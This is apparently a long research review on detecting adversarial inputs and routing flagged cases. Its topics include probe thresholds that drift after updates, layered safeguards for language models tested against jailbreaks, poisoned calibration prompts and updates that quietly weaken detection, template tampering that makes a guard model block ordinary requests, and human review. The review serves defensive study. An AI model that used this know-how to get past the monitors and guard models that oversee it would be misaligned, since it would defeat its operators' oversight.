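The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, the threshold for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update then raises every score, harmful and harmless alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

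Updates can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the change in the false-positive rate using only the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Their predictions were accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, but in only 77.3% of the 22 cases in which the rate had changed.

The rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase and in two of nine in the second. In one other comparison, it fell by at least half, which would make the probe more permissive than its operator intended. The phases used different kinds of updates and fed prompts to the models differently, so the results don't show which updates are safe. In a separate experiment, safety fine-tuning moved the rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning, so an update meant to make a model safer can also disrupt its probe.

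To correct the threshold, the operator only needs to keep the harmless prompts that set the original one, run them through the new model and pick a new threshold from their scores. In the first phase, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts can also provide an early warning. A check that used them to estimate the new false-positive rate caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on the AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

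The stored prompts then need protection too. With 1,000 of them and a target of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Someone who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores to the collection can therefore raise the threshold to the level of those scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controlled the update itself could do subtler damage. In three of five runs, such an update reduced detection for one of three targeted categories of harm without triggering either check. Only a further test with labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed the reduction.

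## Whether stacked detectors fail together, 2021–2026

Operators often run several detectors and flag an input if any of them does, so an attack gets through only if every detector misses it. If two detectors each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. This benefit shrinks or disappears if they tend to miss the same attacks.

### Joining three activation scores

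*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) presents ENAD, a system that combines three detectors that read the same activations: the Mahalanobis distance, LID and a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the activations of clean images and scores a new image by its position relative to that boundary. Each detector scores four or five layers. A logistic regression, trained on examples of an attack, then combines all the scores, so several mildly suspicious scores can together trigger a flag.

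*Unity is strength* tested ENAD on two networks, three image collections and four attacks. When the training and test attacks were the same, ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 combinations, including one tie. The journal version (2023) reports 21. The gains were largest against DeepFool and C&W.

| Network, images and attack | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
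| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.809 | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.823 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, C&W | 0.785 | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.941 |

Adding a weaker detector sometimes helped more than adding a stronger one. In the second row, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the one-class detector raised its AUROC from 0.902 to 0.905, while adding the weaker LID raised it to 0.915, as high as all three together. The one-class and Mahalanobis scores both rescale the activations by how much they vary in clean images, which makes them similar to each other and different from LID.

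Combining detectors can also make detection worse. When Craighero and colleagues trained ENAD only on FGSM and tested it on the other three attacks, it had the highest AUROC in 7 of 18 combinations. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, its AUROC against BIM was 0.603, while the Mahalanobis detector alone reached 0.981. LID alone scored 0.315, well below chance, so ENAD's regression probably gave weight to LID scores that were misleading for this attack.

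Craighero and colleagues expected that an informed attacker would struggle to fool such different detectors at once, but neither version of their paper tests an attack optimised against ENAD. In 2017, He and colleagues had found that combining the detectors of Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their respective colleagues raised the mean L2 distance an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to fool Metzen's detector also fooled Feinman's density detector 92% of the time, though the reverse happened only 18% of the time. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) combined four detectors trained on informed attacks. Against such attacks with a very large L∞ budget of 0.25, the combination had an AUROC of 0.546 on CIFAR-10, which was better than its individual detectors (0.263 to 0.362) but still close to chance.

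### How correlation changes the miss rate

Suppose two detectors judge the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. To see why, record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The average product of the two records is the share that both miss. It equals the product of the averages, p₁p₂, plus the covariance, which is ρ times the two standard deviations. A record that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

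Two independent detectors with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1 both miss 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 of attacks. If their misses have correlation ρ = 0.6, the share rises to 0.02 + 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.092, so adding the weaker detector to the better one only lowers the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.092. In this example ρ cannot exceed 0.67, because at that point the weaker detector misses every attack that the better one misses.

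Overlap does, however, reduce false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 5% of clean inputs together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they flag the same inputs. The ideal pair would therefore miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same clean inputs.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards for language models meet this condition. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They chose it because attacks on it often succeed, and measuring whether safeguards fail together requires enough failures to compare. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily.

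The seven safeguards were:

- a perplexity filter
- a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens without using a model
- a guard model, meaning a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers as allowed or not
- a linear probe on a middle layer's activations
- a linear probe on an early layer's activations
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- an aggregator, which runs the model on four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and follows the majority in answering or refusing.

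The last two change what the model does rather than flag anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the token statistic and both probes to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. They then attacked the model with 100 harmful requests, three times per safeguard, taking the safeguard into account each time.

They distinguished three ways in which safeguards can fail together:

- Shared weak topics: the attacker prepares a separate prompt against each safeguard, and the same harmful requests succeed against both.
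- Shared missed inputs: both safeguards miss the same prompt. The formula above describes this case.
- Failure of the assembled stack: the attacker works against all the safeguards at once.

Two safeguards can be weak on the same topic without missing the same prompts. Suppose a filter misses one wording of a request for a phishing e-mail and a guard model misses another, but each catches the wording the other misses. A stack of both would stop both prompts.

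### Weak topics and missed prompts

Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random choices had an average correlation of 0.620, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. This is the baseline for judging any correlation between safeguards. If the attack always succeeded on half the requests and always failed on the other half, two safeguards that did nothing would have a correlation of 1.

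No pair measurably exceeded the baseline of 0.620. The fifteen pairs without the guard model had correlations of 0.488 to 0.646. Five of these were above the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind it. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, because the guard stopped almost everything and left little to correlate.

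The safeguards were still far from independent, with a mean correlation of 0.585 among the fifteen pairs. The mean fell to 0.171 after Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, so most of the overlap came from topics where the model itself was weak. The study neither found a blind spot specific to a particular pair of safeguards nor ruled one out.

They also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model flagged 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token statistic 7. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe flagged none, so the correlation of 1.000 between them does not establish a shared weakness. Each also had a correlation of 1.000 with having no safeguard at all.

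### A second attack and the whole stack

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model appeared to be the only safeguard that mattered against the first family of attacks, but not against the second, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded under each attack and, in the last column, the share of 100 harmless counterparts that went unanswered.

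| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard | 57% | Not reported | 82% |
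| All seven | 2% | Not reported | 83% |

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It may have contributed little against the second attack, which succeeded 22% of the time without a safeguard and 19% with the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still withstood 81% of the second attack's attempts. The refusal prompt did nothing against the first attack but held the second to 7%.

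Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference against the first attack. Without the guard, those six together let through 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. The predicted rate was 47.3%, the share of requests that had succeeded against every one of the six when each was tested separately.

Chance probably explains much of this gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. The prediction counts a request only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and repeated attacks succeed on partly different requests even when nothing blocks them. By the formula above, two undefended runs with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.620 would both succeed on only 67% of requests. The prediction for the two probes together was also 67%, although neither had blocked any attack in its own test. When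 Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the pair directly, 75% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with no safeguard.

The extra refusals of harmless requests are better evidence of interaction. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The result was the same in all three repetitions. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its answer, and together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

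### What the probes detected

The middle-layer probe separated plain harmful requests from their harmless counterparts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests but none of the 300 attacked versions. The attack lowered the probe's score by 66.4 points on average, and the highest-scoring attacked prompt reached −10.5, below the blocking threshold of −5.2. The probe also missed most prompts from attacks that weren't aimed at it. It flagged only 30 of the 800 shared prompts, 700 of which came from attacks on other safeguards or on the undefended model.

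Its threshold did not transfer between kinds of harmless text. When set to flag 1% of general instructions, it flagged 26% of the harmless counterparts. The early-layer probe distinguished two harmless collections from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.643), so it was mostly detecting something other than harm.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe had a much higher block rate, stopping 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the attack had succeeded against the undefended model for only one of those 48. A high block rate can therefore come almost entirely from blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

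### What remains of the case for layering

The study covers one stack, two older open models of the same size, and harmful requests made in a single message. Its correlations were hard to interpret on Llama-2, where the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests and the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs. The results may not carry over to current models or to stacks whose members are all strong.

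Operators still have a reason to use several safeguards. They don't know which attack is coming, and the guard model and the refusal prompt each did well against the attack that defeated the other. A stack of the two might therefore resist both attacks, although Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of a stack against the second. The stack would also refuse more harmless requests.

Safeguards that work in very different ways may share fewer misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. With two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both instead of the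 expected 1.1%, a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above. Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared misses.

As with ENAD, a detector's accuracy alone did not show how much it would add to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. Before the addition, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and related systems, so even fully independent errors would have left a large gap there.

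Yang found no measurable correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they were independent. On another team's collection of risky code, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. None of these tests included an informed attacker, who could write an action that matches none of the rules and then focus on fooling the judge.

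## What happens to a flagged input

Flagging an input helps only if the system has a fallback, something it does instead of giving its normal answer. The best threshold for a detector depends on the fallback's drawbacks and how many attacks it stops. Statisticians studied when a classifier should withhold its answer decades before anyone built a detector for adversarial inputs.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

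*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for refusing and how a system's error rate depends on its refusal rate. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and a refusal costs c. If the most probable class has a probability of 0.7, answering costs 0.3 on average, so refusing is better when c is below 0.3. In general, the system should refuse the input x when

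max P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c, taken over all classes y.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of c = 0.2. The system answers if either class has a probability above 0.8 and refuses otherwise, so it treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost can vary with the input.

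Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that it rarely does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Adversarial inputs cause such errors. For example, an attacker who uses the C&W attack with a large confidence margin can give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 then accepts the wrong answer.

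*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case with unfamiliar inputs in which Chow's rule accepts every input, although the best policy is to reject them all. An adversarial input can escape both kinds of rejection if the classifier is confident about it and the activations it produces look normal.

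Selective classification replaces the cost of a refusal with a limit on errors or refusals. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. A system that answers 900 of 1,000 inputs and gets 18 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.9 and a selective risk of 2%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose g. The operator can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Fixing the coverage suits an operator whose reviewers can handle only a certain number of cases.

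Neither approach considers whether the person who receives the case will do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, included the expert's errors in the loss:

L = E[1(f(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, m is the expert's answer, and r(x) = 1 means that the system defers to the expert. The best policy is to defer when

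max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the expert's errors are replaced by a fixed cost c, this becomes Chow's rule.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag gave the classifier one extra output for "defer". The loss for each example is

−ln s_y − 1(m = y) · ln s_defer,

where the values s come from a softmax over all the outputs. The second term rewards deferring only when the expert was right. Suppose the best label is correct 80% of the time for some kind of input and the expert 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the label's output is 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 and the "defer" output is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers.

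Learning to defer works only if the training data show how the expert performs on the cases that matter. A system trained only on ordinary difficult images doesn't learn how well experts handle attacked ones. Experts' performance can also change over time, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. Because "defer" is another output of the network, an informed attacker can try to lower its score along with the correct label's.

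### When a review is worth its cost

For a suspected attack, the decision depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the input is an attack, h the share of attacks that the reviewer catches, C_miss the cost of letting an attack through, and C_review the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected cost is p · C_miss. With one, the operator pays C_review, and the attacks that the reviewer misses still cost p · (1 − h) · C_miss. Subtracting one from the other shows that a review pays when

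p · h · C_miss > C_review.

If a missed attack costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, a perfect reviewer (h = 1) should see every input with a probability of attack above 0.5%. A reviewer who catches only half the attacks (h = 0.5) should see only those above 1%.

These limits are stricter than they look. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, if a detector has a 5% false-positive rate, only 0.2% of the inputs it flags are attacks, so reviewing all of them would not be worthwhile. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates, assuming the detector still catches 95 attacks.

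| False-positive rate | Cost of reviewing every flag | Saved if h = 1 | Saved if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,450 | 95,000 | 47,500 |
| 1% | 50,470 | 95,000 | 47,500 |
| 0.1% | about 5,500 | 95,000 | 47,500 |

At a 1% false positive rate, reviewing every flagged input is worthwhile only if the reviewer is good. An operator can do better by reviewing only the most suspicious flags, but this requires converting the detector's score into a probability p that the input is an attack. The operator can estimate p from the share of real attacks among past inputs with similar scores, though the estimate goes out of date when attackers change their methods.

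A shortage of reviewers may force a higher threshold. Suppose they can handle 1,000 of a million daily inputs, which fixes the coverage at 99.9%. The operator should send them the 1,000 inputs with the highest p · h · C_miss. If the lowest-ranked of these has a 3% probability of being an attack, the effective threshold is 3% instead of 0.5%. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing the next input would cost 5 and prevent an expected loss of about 30, so hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile.

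The calculation so far assumes that unreviewed inputs go through, but the system could also refuse them automatically. If refusing a clean input costs 20, automatic refusal costs (1 − p) · 20 on average. With a perfect reviewer, review then has the lowest average cost for inputs with p between 0.5% and 75%. If the reviewer misses half the attacks, that range shrinks to between 1% and 2.9%, and the system should refuse anything more suspicious without review. Sending the most suspicious cases to a person therefore makes sense only if that person is good at recognising attacks.

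### Fallbacks by setting

The right fallback also depends on how quickly the system has to act. Zhang and colleagues, whose certified detector refuses inputs with small margins, allow tens of milliseconds for a car's perception system and hundreds for content moderation and biometric login. No person can review a case that fast, so the system needs a safe way to wait or a fallback that runs automatically. The first three fallbacks in the table come from Zhang and colleagues.

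| Setting | Fallback | What stops the attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Human review | The forbidden content is still visible to a person | Reviewer's time and a delayed post |
| Biometric login | A second factor, such as a code | The code doesn't depend on the attacked image | A few seconds of the user's time |
| Driving | A safe stop | The car no longer relies on the suspicious image | A stationary vehicle, possibly in traffic |
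| Language-model service | Refusal | The user gets no answer | A legitimate request goes unanswered |
| Language-model service | A more cautious model | The replacement model is less able or less willing to help with harm | A less useful answer |
| Language-model service | Delayed review | The operator can block the account later | Loss of privacy and reviewer's time |

A fallback works best when it relies on information that the attacker hasn't altered. A second factor does this well, because perturbing a photograph of a face doesn't affect a code sent to a phone. It is also a small enough burden that many false alarms are tolerable.

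False alarms are a much bigger problem when the response is a safe stop. Zhang and colleagues write that a driving system can handle cautious refusals by falling back on a safe stop. But even at 3.6% false positives, the best rate they report on ImageNet, a ten-frame-per-second camera would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds if errors were independent, and a car can't stop each time. It could wait for several suspicious frames in a row, or slow down and check other sensors first, but this would give an attack more time to work.

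In language-model services, refusal is the simplest fallback, but it lets attackers see that their attempt failed and try another wording. Sending the input to a more cautious model gives legitimate users some answer and reveals less about the detector. This helps only if the attack doesn't transfer to that model or the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Delayed review doesn't interrupt anyone and gives reviewers time to read a whole conversation, but it can't take back an answer the user has already received. It therefore suits misuse that takes many requests better than misuse that needs a single answer.

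In OpenAI's layered safeguards, described earlier, a second model decides cases of possible biological misuse, and people decide the most suspicious cases involving the company's internal agents.

### Whether reviewers can recognise an attack

If an attacker has changed each pixel of a flagged image by a tiny amount, a reviewer may be unable to detect the tampering but can still read the image correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, added one fixed noise pattern to images of bowel tissue. The accuracy of a classifier built on the pathology model UNI2-h fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, although the attacked images looked almost the same as the originals. A pathologist who examined such an image without the model's help would probably still identify the tissue.

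The situation is worse when the attack changes the medical content itself. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained generative networks to insert signs of cancer into normal mammograms and remove them from images of cancer patients. They tested a diagnostic model on altered versions of 363 images that it had classified correctly. The alterations changed the diagnosis for 251 images (69.1%), including 95.5% of those with cancer and 65.5% of those without. A radiologist who trusts an altered image may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model.

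Five breast-imaging specialists, with experience ranging from less than one year to 14 years, tried to recognise the altered images. They labelled each image as real, not real or unsure, and did not make a diagnosis. The study had five sessions:

1. The readers looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were real.
2. They judged another 100 real mammograms without being told that all of them were real.
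3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two.
5. They judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

The table shows the share of images that each reader identified correctly before and after the training in session 4.

| Reader's experience | Altered images, before | Altered images, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
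|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the readers recognised 46% of altered images before training and 49% after, while their accuracy on real images fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training shows promise, but only the reader with 12 years of experience improved clearly without losing much accuracy on real images. The reader with 13 years caught more altered images mainly by judging more images of both kinds to be altered. Taking longer didn't help either, as the two slowest readers in session 3 (100 and 136 minutes) had the lowest overall accuracy, while the most accurate reader took 51 minutes.

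In the review calculation, a reader who catches 46% of attacks has an h of 0.46, which raises the threshold for review from 0.5% to about 1.1%. Wrongly rejecting real images adds a further cost. The least experienced reader failed to recognise 39% of real images in session 3. If each wrong refusal costs 20, these errors would add an average of nearly 8 to the cost of reviewing a clean image, more than the 5 for the review itself.

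Radiologists in a hospital might do better than this test suggests. They can compare an image with earlier scans and the patient's notes, which an attacker may not be able to alter. The study also used images at reduced resolution. But half of its test images were altered, far more than any hospital should expect.

### Detectors on cancer images

Detectors might recognise tampering that radiologists can't see. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared five detectors on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were neural networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, and the other three applied logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest (a combination of decision trees) to features from a DenseNet. All five were trained on clean images and images attacked with BIM.

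The table gives results for PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.004, about one grey level in an 8-bit image.

| Images | Diagnostic accuracy, clean | Diagnostic accuracy, attacked | Detection accuracy, ResNet | Detection accuracy, DenseNet | Detection accuracy, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 90.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 67.1% |
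| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 7.7% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Joel and colleagues point out that these attacks also changed fewer diagnoses, so the missed images were on average less dangerous. Training a detector on smaller perturbations made it better at finding them, but when the training perturbations became too small, the detector could no longer learn to tell clean images from attacked ones.

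The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, so the near-perfect results are little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knows that one is present. The results also concern a different problem from the radiologist study. Tiny changes to many pixels leave statistical traces that earlier detectors could find, but a generated tumour may have few such traces and still mislead a doctor.

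Joel and colleagues also measured how much detection improved diagnosis on test sets in which half the images were attacked. They removed the images that the ResNet detector flagged and counted any clean images among them as errors. Accuracy on CT scans rose from 50.6% to 75.6%, almost exactly the model's accuracy on clean scans. The detector achieved this by removing the attacked half of the test set, and someone still has to diagnose those patients. On MRI scans, detection raised accuracy from 50.0% to 74.1%, while adversarial training raised it to 87.9% without sending any images to a reviewer.

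### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

The radiologists in the mammogram study worked without a model's diagnosis or a detector's warning, but reviewers of flagged inputs may see both, and either can influence their judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A reviewer who sees that the model has diagnosed cancer starts from the answer the attacker chose. Human review helps against small perturbations mainly because a person can still read the image correctly, and automation bias would weaken that advantage. An operator can reduce the risk by asking for the reviewer's own reading before showing the model's answer.

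Alarm fatigue works in the opposite direction, since people who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. In the earlier example with 5% false positives, a reviewer would see about 526 clean inputs for every attack. If fatigue lowers h from 1 to 0.5, the reviewer misses half of the attacks the detector flagged. Lowering the detector's threshold can let more attacks through overall, because the extra flags make the reviewer less attentive.

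Zhou and colleagues' results are some evidence that the mix of cases matters. When all 100 images were real but the readers didn't know it, three of the five readers each recognised only 53% to 60% of them. One of these three recognised 94% of the real images in the next session, when half the images were altered. Practice may explain part of her improvement, but the altered images also gave her something to compare the real ones with. Reviewers would rarely have that comparison if almost all the inputs in their queue were clean.

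Even a good reviewer would then reject mostly clean inputs. Suppose the reader who recognised 71% of altered and 94% of real images reviewed the 50,090 flags from the earlier example. At the same rates, she would catch 67 of the 95 attacks and wrongly reject about 3,000 clean inputs, so only about 2% of her rejections would be attacks.

### Provoking false alarms on purpose

A false alarm denies a user normal service, so an attacker may try to cause false alarms instead of avoiding detection. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed this is possible with language models. Their attacker tampers with the template that a victim's software adds to every request. A short, seemingly harmless addition to it made the guard model Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the victim's requests. They also showed that someone who can corrupt a model's fine-tuning data can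 make the model refuse ordinary requests.

Both attacks require access to the victim's software or to the model's training, which many attackers lack. But the damage could be serious if a hospital or bank depends on the service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao therefore want evaluators to test whether safeguards withstand deliberate false alarms as well as jailbreaks. Image detectors have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found earlier that tiny changes to almost any handwritten digit could make one system refuse it.

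Attackers can also overload human review. Suppose reviewers can handle the usual 1,000 flagged inputs a day, and an attacker adds 9,000 harmless decoys that trigger the detector. If all the flags look equally suspicious, each input has a 10% chance of review. The operator then has to let the other 9,000 through or refuse them all, including those from legitimate users. Limiting the number of flagged inputs per account would make this attack harder, though an attacker could open more accounts.

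The fallback may also be easier to defeat than the system it replaces. If a phone accepts a four-digit code whenever its face detector raises an alarm, a thief who has seen the owner type the code can trigger the alarm on purpose. Requiring the code in addition to a successful face check would prevent this. An attacker who can't make a self-driving car misread a sign might still make it stop by showing it an image that looks like an attack.

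### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on detection and human review for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires technical measures that include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Robustness measures may also include backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no minimum detection rate, and "where appropriate" allows defences other than a detector.

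The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its limits and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. As with stacked detectors, a second person would help against adversarial inputs only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

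Article 14 requires that overseers have the means to do their job, which are easier to provide than good judgement. A stop button is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell that an image is false. Overseers are also required to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about the bias doesn't ensure that they resist it.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates for the high-risk rules:

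- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, and notes that the original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

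Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would define compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
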